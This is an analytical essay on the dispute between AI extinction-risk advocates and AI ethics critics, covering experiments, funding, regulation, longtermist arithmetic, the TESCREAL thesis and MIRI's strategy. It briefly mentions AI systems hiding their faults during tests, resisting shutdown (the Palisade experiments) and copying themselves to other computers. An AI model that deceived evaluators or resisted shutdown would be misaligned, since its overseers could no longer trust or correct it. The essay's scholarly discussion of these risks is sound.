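The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom could take part twice. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

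Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

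The headlines about extinction did what one would expect to fears of extinction. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time. The results for those were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
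|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The *P* values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

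Only one of the seven effects is in the direction the critics predict. It was highly significant before the adjustment and narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold afterwards. But it amounts to less than a twentieth of the scale, and it did not appear in the larger experiment a few weeks later. The only clearly significant effect is in the opposite direction, perhaps because bad news of one kind about AI makes people readier to believe bad news of another. That effect was also weaker when the experiment was repeated. The safest conclusion is that a few headlines about extinction change people's concern about immediate harms very little in either direction.

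People in all the groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about the same. That is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity, and it suggests that people don't use a ten-point scale of significance the way effective altruists would.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The author complains that Hoes called the danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and takes this as a sign that any bias she had ran against its result. That makes the finding more credible, but "simply is not true" goes well beyond what the study found. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does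 not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments are also limited because the researchers asked everyone about the immediate harms. Asking people whether AI will spread misinformation reminds them that it might. The experiments could therefore miss the ordinary kind of distraction, in which people agree that a problem is serious when somebody mentions it but don't otherwise think about it. Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, which is much less exposure than a year of front pages.

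An experiment of this kind also cannot show what legislators or funders do. Participants can give two harms a higher score at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI cannot spend the same afternoon on facial recognition, and a foundation has a limited budget. Legislators also listen to lobbyists, party leaders and a few advisers, who may have very different worries from the people who fill in online surveys. Public concern does eventually affect what legislators and funders do, so the experiments rule out one way in which talk of extinction might have done damage.

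### What the news covers

News coverage is a better place to look for displacement because editors have a fixed amount of space. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms (2025)* sorted the risks in news stories from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks such as emotional harm, and content safety, which includes hate speech and pornographic deepfakes. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. They therefore can't have pushed most of the others out of the news, although they may have taken some of their space during the burst of interest in spring 2023.

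*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media (2025)* found that American outlets' political leaning was associated with how much they covered the safety and failures of AI systems (*P* = 0.002). Such coverage was low overall, and within it right-leaning outlets concentrated on machines that might annihilate humanity or escape its control. If extinction stories displaced other coverage in America, the effect was probably most noticeable to readers of right-leaning outlets.

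Some campaigners think extinction is a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, argue that warnings about it have not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They also tested messages and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings count against the fear that extinction talk monopolises public attention. They do little to address Gebru's concern, however, because a campaign about jobs and loneliness can neglect migrants and data workers as easily as one about extinction.

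### Two research communities

Crowding out seems most plausible in research, since the same young computer scientist could study either deceptive models or discriminatory ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two subjects are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to select those on safety or ethics, which came to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

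They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and otherwise as mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Safety research had therefore not replaced ethics research at these conferences by 2025, though ethics research might have grown faster without it. The counts also depend on the choice of conferences, since two of the twelve specialise in ethics and much safety research is never presented at a conference.

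Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community. They also found that a chain of up to five collaborations could connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they kept the network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The gap between the communities is real, but it looks moderate in the second comparison.

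Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that very few people connect the two communities, and they call the connection extremely fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a normal feature of scientific collaboration, which is that a few people write papers with many others. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the figure fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled network. The two communities also don't seem to be separate camps, since 51 percent of authors in the network matched keywords from both lists.

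This separation isn't evidence that one community takes money from the other. Chemists and historians rarely write papers together either, and neither group takes the other's funding. But the separation weakens a common defense of safety research, that its tools will also help with present harms. For instance, a method for seeing inside a model might reveal that it uses race to judge loan applications. If the researchers seldom work together, there will be fewer of these benefits. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and shared tests to encourage collaboration. One proposed test would require a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards while also treating social groups fairly.

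They decline to judge the distraction argument, but present it alongside engineers' complaint that AI ethics demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. Each community therefore has a reason to think the other is wasting its time.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, question whether safety research is mostly about extinction. They searched two large databases in November 2023, followed references from influential papers, and read the 383 papers that met their criteria. They sorted these into eight categories of risk. The largest was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail when their data are messy, and the next was a lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and models nobody can interpret. The few papers that discussed existential risk directly were in the smallest category.

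They fear that tying AI safety to extinction drives away researchers who don't share that worry, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the danger against safety measures in general. All three would harm safety work, so effective altruists have as much reason to care about them as anyone.

However, their review is a poor guide to the work that effective altruists and rationalists do. They searched for papers containing words such as "robust", which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering. They also left out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many of the people most worried about extinction publish. And most peer-reviewed safety research may concern today's systems without addressing the harm those systems do to people. For example, an image classifier that copes better with blurry photographs doesn't help the workers and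 migrants in DAIR's reply.

### Where the money would have gone

The Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society. Nobody knows how much the foundations would have given if the public had never heard of extinction risk, and a few grants are a small sample. But the grants fit better with the idea that general alarm about AI helps work on both extinction risk and present harms than with the idea that the two compete for a fixed budget.

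Whether extinction risk crowds out present harms also depends on the funder. If Dustin Moskovitz and his advisers stopped believing in extinction risk, they might well go back to funding malaria nets and pandemic work, and AI ethics would gain little. The victims of crowding out would then more likely be poor families in malarial countries than the people Gebru has in mind. But a science agency with a fixed budget for "trustworthy AI" has to divide it between extinction risk and present harms, and a company with a fixed number of jobs for people who check its models has to divide those too. Crowding out is most likely in places like these, though no study has yet measured it there.

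### What governments did

The first big test of the regulation claim came at the end of October 2023, when Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI. Extinction had by then been in the news for six months. The order put new duties on developers of the most powerful models, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. His administration thought the protections against discrimination and those against extinction had both gone too far.

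The British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days after Biden issued his order, gives the critics better evidence. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects connected to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already handling bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if the others do their share, but the summit still matches what Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, a meeting about "safety" at which most of AI ethics was a side issue. Roytburg and Miller see the same pattern in international reports, some of which concentrate on control and extinction while others, such as UNESCO's recommendations, cover fairness and leave out catastrophe.

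The suspicion that such rules favor big companies doesn't fit what happened in California in 2024. Legislators there passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions from developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Many people who feared extinction supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition suggests that they didn't expect to profit from it. But the bill was designed to spare small firms, and a licensing system for all powerful models could still favor big companies.

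### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Price replies to Nature that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. His example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned them about the cold. NASA's managers claimed to aim for one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. For AI, he suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He argues that anyone who dismisses extinction has to be confident that the risk is below that limit, and he doubts that the editors of a journal could be.

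This is a good reply to the charge of "fearmongering", but it doesn't show how much time people should give the danger. Price treats a false alarm as doing little harm compared with ignoring a real one, whereas the critics' main objection is that the false alarm itself harms people. He recognises that resources are limited, and recommends that the same community study both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about AI now will limit the choices people have later.

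Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, written for Time in August 2023, similarly argue that solving today's problems could help to prevent extinction. The overlap is clearest in audits and liability. A company that lets outside inspectors examine its model for racial bias has already accepted outside scrutiny, and other inspectors can test whether the model deceives its users. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their products do gives them a reason to be careful about both small and large harms. Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors asked for what amounts to liability, without using the term, and Matthew Barnett proposed compulsory insurance as an alternative to a pause.

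Measures against present harms and measures against extinction overlap only in part. An audit for biased hiring needs data about job applicants and expertise in employment law, while a test for dangerous hacking needs security experts. A regulator with twenty posts has to choose which specialists to hire. Liability works badly for extinction because no one would be alive to bring a claim. Watermarks help readers spot a fake photograph but don't help control a system that copies itself to another computer.

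A remedy for one harm can make another worse. Publishing training data and model designs, as DAIR wants, would let the public see whose work companies took and what prejudices they built in. But people who fear that terrorists will copy a dangerous model want many of those details kept secret. Giving inspectors confidential access is an obvious compromise, but it would leave the knowledge with a small group of companies and officials, and disappoint critics who want ordinary people to have a say. A pause is less divisive than it looks, because it would stop companies building larger models, a trend that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticises. It would still leave every existing product on sale.

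Some disagreements would remain even if the two sides compromised on remedies. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports on a group of academic ethicists who object to technology leaders "monopolizing global discourse". Their objection is as much to who speaks as to what they say. *How to Engage with AI 4 Social Justice Actors*, a post on the EA Forum, calls critics such as Gebru and Mitchell natural allies, because they too fear a few companies holding too much power, and urges effective altruists to support them. It also notes that Gebru had recently tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". An agreement on audits would be unlikely to win her over, because she objects to the movement's philosophy as well as its priorities. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper in which she and the philosopher Émile Torres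 link the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics.

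## Objections to longtermist values and to a closed community

A calculation in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is central to the philosophy that Gebru and Torres attack. Bostrom asked how many people could live on the energy from stars that now goes unused. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

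Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the largest total of worthwhile lives should put safety ahead of speed, even though numbers like these seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down technology by decades at most, so whether humanity reaches the stars matters far more than when. He reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

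Bostrom thought many moral views besides utilitarianism would lead to the same conclusion, as long as they give a person's welfare full weight regardless of when the person lives or how many other happy people there are. Some critics reject that condition. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, complains in Compact that effective altruists treat a parent's preference for their own child as an evolutionary defect. He adds that longtermists have extended their impartiality to more than 10⁵⁸ possible future beings, some of them digital. Estimates of risk can't settle a disagreement about what people owe to strangers. But extinction would kill Thibeau's family too, so someone with his loyalties still has a reason to care whether the danger is real.

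### The calculation with constant risk

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will improve explosively, accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument and questions the numbers. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and in each century there is the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

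*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20 percent, which is close to what many people who worry about existential risk estimate for this century, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving one century, a 64 percent chance of surviving two, and so on. The whole future is then worth only 4*v*. If a huge effort cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, the future would be worth 4.1*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v*. Even removing this century's risk completely adds just one century's worth of value, because the people saved still face a 20 percent risk in every later century.

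In this model, halving a 20 percent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 percent risk, although pessimists usually assume that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. If we count percentage points instead, prevention is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point from a 20 percent risk is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of human existence, whereas Bostrom's figure for one point was over 10 million years.

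Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far ahead it is, the 10 percent cut in risk is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of that distance, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. Cutting the risk by 10 percent in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth about 0.56*v*, because the remaining 18 percent risk per century still ends most futures quickly.

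Extinction still matters on this argument. A tenth of a century is ten years of life for all of humanity, and few charities could claim anything close to that. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. In this model, a gift that lowers the risk by a trillionth of its level gains a trillionth of *v*, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

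### If the danger passes

The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that civilisations go through a dangerous period after they acquire powerful technology and before they learn to handle it. If humanity gets through this "time of perils", the risk falls and the future may be very long. Thorstad works out what a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would then be worth. His formula gives these values when the risk is 20 percent a century until the danger passes:

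| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The figure of 200*v* comes from multiplying the value of the safe future by the added chance of reaching it. At a risk of 0.01 percent per century, that future is worth 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent raises the chance of reaching it by two percentage points, and 2 percent of 9,999 is just under 200.

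So the value of the same achievement can vary by a factor of 2,000 depending on what happens in the far future. It reaches 200*v* only if the danger ends within about a century and the risk from all causes, including wars and technologies nobody has thought of, then falls to a two-thousandth of its present level and stays there for about a million years. Later centuries must also be at least as good as this one.

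Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall sharply are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but says little about how or when. Thorstad argues that even if all nations acted as one, this would help less than people hope. A country with 5 percent of the world's population would then act for twenty times as many people, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by a far larger factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 economic model, suggested that rich societies would eventually spend so much on safety that the risk would shrink towards zero. But the danger in his model comes from consumption, whereas effective altruists mostly fear new technology. Some safety research also creates new dangers, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

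Thorstad expressly leaves out the argument that matters most to people who worry about AI, which is that a superintelligence under human control might itself end the time of perils, for instance by giving one authority the power to manage every other risk. Anyone who expects superintelligence this century therefore has a reason to think the dangerous period will be short. But a single authority that can prevent every catastrophe for a million years sounds a lot like the permanent tyranny that longtermists count as an existential catastrophe.

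Longtermists don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 200*v* figure is right and a 90 percent chance that the risk stays constant, the expected value is still about 20*v*. Critics object that this method lets a small probability of an enormous benefit decide everything. They have a point, but 10 percent is not extremely small, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

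Thorstad examined the arithmetic further in another paper. According to an EA Forum post, *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he believes leading models leave out morally relevant quantities and so inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. Such models can require risk to be very low. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of surviving the billion years Bostrom considers, the average risk per century would have to be about 1.4 in a million.

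### The case without future generations

Concern about AI risk does not require longtermism if dangerous AI may arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive, and many effective altruists are lukewarm about longtermism anyway. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. He thought this made extinction a very important problem, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, but not the only one that mattered.

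Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent by 2070 includes outcomes in which humans permanently lose power but survive. If it were instead the probability that everyone would die, the expected loss would be over 400 million lives, since more than eight billion people are now alive. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life, $1 billion spent on bednets saves about 180,000 people. The same money spent on AI safety would save as many living people, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 44,000, for example from 5 percent to 4.998 percent. Nobody knows whether $1 billion of alignment research would do that, but someone who thinks it would can prefer it to bednets without giving any weight to future generations.

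The case for reducing AI risk for the sake of people alive today would not apply to a danger 200 years away, since none of them would live to suffer from it. The case also assumes that AI would bring them little benefit in exchange for the risk, and Bostrom no longer thinks this is a safe assumption.

### Would living people want to hurry?

At the end of his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that people who care only about those already alive have to balance safety against speed, because the living can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom (2026) works out that balance in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day.

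He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

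(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. That limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The next model allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting costs lives, because people go on dying of other causes. It is worthwhile for as long as another year of research reduces the danger by more than the year's deaths cost. Bostrom's formula gives the following results, with every year of life counting equally:

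| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The 1 percent row shows what follows from the values built into the model. If safety research is going badly, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting would achieve little and people would die in the meantime. Someone who put the risk of a launch at 5 percent would wait only if researchers were removing more than a third of the remaining risk each year. At 95 percent, which is nearer to Yudkowsky's view, a wait of 15 years can make sense even for someone who ignores future generations.

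Bostrom adds that people who are averse to gambling with the years they already have should wait longer, while people who expect life to be much better afterwards should usually hurry. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. This plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is close to the surgical pause that Alexander described in 2023.

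One of his scenarios strengthens the case for a pause. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 percent without superintelligence, a 50-year wait for it might be no worse for living people than a wait of less than ten years is now. Advocates of a pause who want to keep specialised medical AI therefore have a good answer to anyone who accuses them of condemning the sick.

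Bostrom is one of the main influences on Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, but Häggström was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!* he objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody launched a superintelligence. He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He thinks most people would refuse to take the question seriously if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000.

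The objection about consent exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and the operation endangers only him. Superintelligence would be an operation on everyone, including healthy children who could wait. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have an interest in an earlier launch than the young and the comfortable, and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait further. But adding up life expectancies doesn't give one group the right to risk another's lives. Supporters of speed can answer that nobody asked dying people to consent to a pause either. Most people, however, see a difference between killing someone and delaying a cure, which the model doesn't account for.

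Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom left out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the paper was getting too long, and may never write it. He also told critics there that he wasn't endorsing a view that counts only existing people, and that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom states that the paper implies no particular policy, but he did choose which analysis to publish first.

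The missing half would probably have favored delay. By the 2003 reasoning, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with even a small gain in safety. Longtermism is therefore the strongest reason for patience, although critics blame it for making its followers careless of people alive today. Concern for those people can instead justify taking a gamble.

Bostrom also lists about a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including an exemption for armies that would shift research to the military. Advocates of a pause replied on LessWrong that much of the list describes pauses that fail. A treaty that countries secretly break, for example, hasn't paused anything. This is true by definition, but it does little to address Bostrom's concern, because governments have to choose among the pauses they can bring about.

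### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Extropians were an optimistic and mostly libertarian group of transhumanists who gathered around a magazine and a mailing list from the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion and want to bring it about safely. Modern cosmists hope that humans and machines will spread through the universe together.

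Gebru and Torres argue that these movements form one family that descends from early twentieth-century British and American eugenics and supplies much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can. In their view, people who expect AGI to create a paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone share a picture of the future in which a godlike machine is the centre of history. They say both groups divert attention from people harmed by existing products.

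Much of Gebru and Torres's evidence concerns individuals. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and both he and Yudkowsky were active on the extropians' mailing list. In a 1996 email to that list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur, for which he apologised in 2023. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he mentioned the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, but thought other developments would make it irrelevant. Gebru and Torres also trace the money and friendships that link these circles to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

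These links are real, and Yudkowsky's early plans to build a superintelligence fit the thesis well, but the claim of descent is weaker. Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and that does not make wildlife conservation a branch of eugenics. In 1955, before most of the seven movements existed, computer scientists proposed to simulate every feature of intelligence. Effective altruism owes more to Peter Singer's essay on famine than to transhumanism, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI after long careers in machine learning. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and former head of the World Transhumanist Association, compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and criticized it for leaving out transhumanism's left-wing tradition.

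Even a completely accurate history of where these beliefs came from wouldn't show that any of them are false. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who created much of modern statistics, and researchers now use their methods to detect racial bias in software. The thesis also groups Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with people who are trying to build it. The grouping may explain why they use the same vocabulary, but it doesn't help much in predicting what any of them will do.

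History is more relevant to the question of whose ideas of a better humanity will guide the technology. A person who ranks human lives by intelligence may design a future that many disabled people would hate, so it is reasonable to ask about such views when somebody proposes to reshape the species. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. Engineers can test whether a system works only if it has a defined task, such as reading X-rays, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems of that kind instead of machines that are supposed to do everything. Many people who fear extinction could agree with this proposal.

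### How the community produces its knowledge

The same issue of *First Monday* carried an ethnography of AI safety by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors. Unlike Gebru and Torres, who looked at ancestry, they studied how the community works now in four settings: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral convictions and standards for what counts as knowledge.

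Their main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover AI risk on LessWrong, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win a grant from Open Philanthropy, and post the results on a forum where readers vote on them. On these forums, votes from users with a good record count for more, so established members have more say over which arguments newcomers see. Forecasters use the best-known arguments to estimate the danger, and funders use the estimates to decide what to pay for. A shared assumption can survive this process without much outside scrutiny, even if no one conspires or censors anything. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and government carry the assumption with them.

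Prizes can work the same way, since the people who set the question and choose the judges usually belong to the community. But they can also reward dissent. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and gave one of its two first prizes to Quintin Pope, who argued that a standard comparison with human evolution was no reason to expect AI to turn dangerous suddenly. Several other winners also argued that the danger was lower than many in the community believed.

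An ethnography like this is good at showing how a group reaches its beliefs, but it cannot show how many members hold them or whether they are true. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose settings where the community's members are most visible to one another. An engineer who works on safety at a large company and never reads the EA Forum would hardly appear. They also had no comparison group, although economists and physicists, too, share papers before peer review, recommend one another's students and depend on a few funders. Closeness is a more serious problem in AI safety because many of the field's central claims concern systems that don't exist yet, so there are fewer opportunities for an experiment to prove the community wrong.

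In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University argues that alignment researchers need stricter habits than other AI researchers, because they have to show that something terrible won't happen, and a system may hide its faults during tests. Under the eight principles Navaie proposes, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, publish failed experiments, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. They would match the strength of their claims to the evidence, keep a running list of what they don't know, and label speculation as speculation. For any major claim that a system is safe, they would commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it. Anyone who withheld dangerous details would have to list them, give reasons and explain how a qualified outsider could get access.

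To test whether his proposal was needed, Navaie read ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie did all the scoring himself. He calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Such checks do happen, as when researchers at Google DeepMind re-examined Palisade's shutdown experiments and found a less alarming explanation. A larger study with a second reader is under way.

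The principles would help most where outsiders can repeat an experiment. They are harder to apply inside companies, which keep their strongest models secret, and nearly impossible to apply to arguments about a superintelligence that nobody has built. Navaie himself says that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, which is close to what Gebru and Torres claim. Disclosure is also a limited remedy for close networks. Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI in 2017 and still recommended the $30 million grant.

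## 2024 and 2025: the dispute over a mass movement and over AI companies

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the three, Tasha McCauley, also had ties to effective altruism. Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. He returned in less than a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

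Many commentators blamed Altman's dismissal on effective altruists' fear of AI. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. Whatever the directors' motive, the affair counted against the theory behind the 2017 grant that a seat on the board would bring influence. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make the staff accept it. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

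### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI had been losing faith in quiet technical work for other reasons. Soares admitted in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and late in 2021 Yudkowsky still saw no way to avert disaster through hard work alone. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research from then on, reversing its 2013 choice.

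The public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's essay was the most visited page on Time's website for a week. When Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate, opened a forum on AI in 2023, he asked everyone present for their probability of doom, while senators and their staff took notes. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI called public communication and policy change its "new top priority".

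Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that the plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of looked worse. His colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote. She expected to achieve more in the next one to three years by influencing decision makers in AI companies and building agreement among researchers than by hoping for strong regulation. She thought that officials lacked good technical arguments and that MIRI was unusually well placed to supply them, ideally with experiments to back them up.

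LessWrong readers had other doubts. One pointed out that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Another feared that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment appeared to go well for a few years, because most people couldn't tell real progress from fake and would stop listening to MIRI about everything else.

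In May, MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers and their advisers, especially those with a background in national security. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected officials try to please voters. Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to hoard credibility. The manager refused, partly because plenty of organisations were already doing that, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Another reason was that a request as large as a worldwide shutdown makes sense only to people who have heard the whole reason for it.

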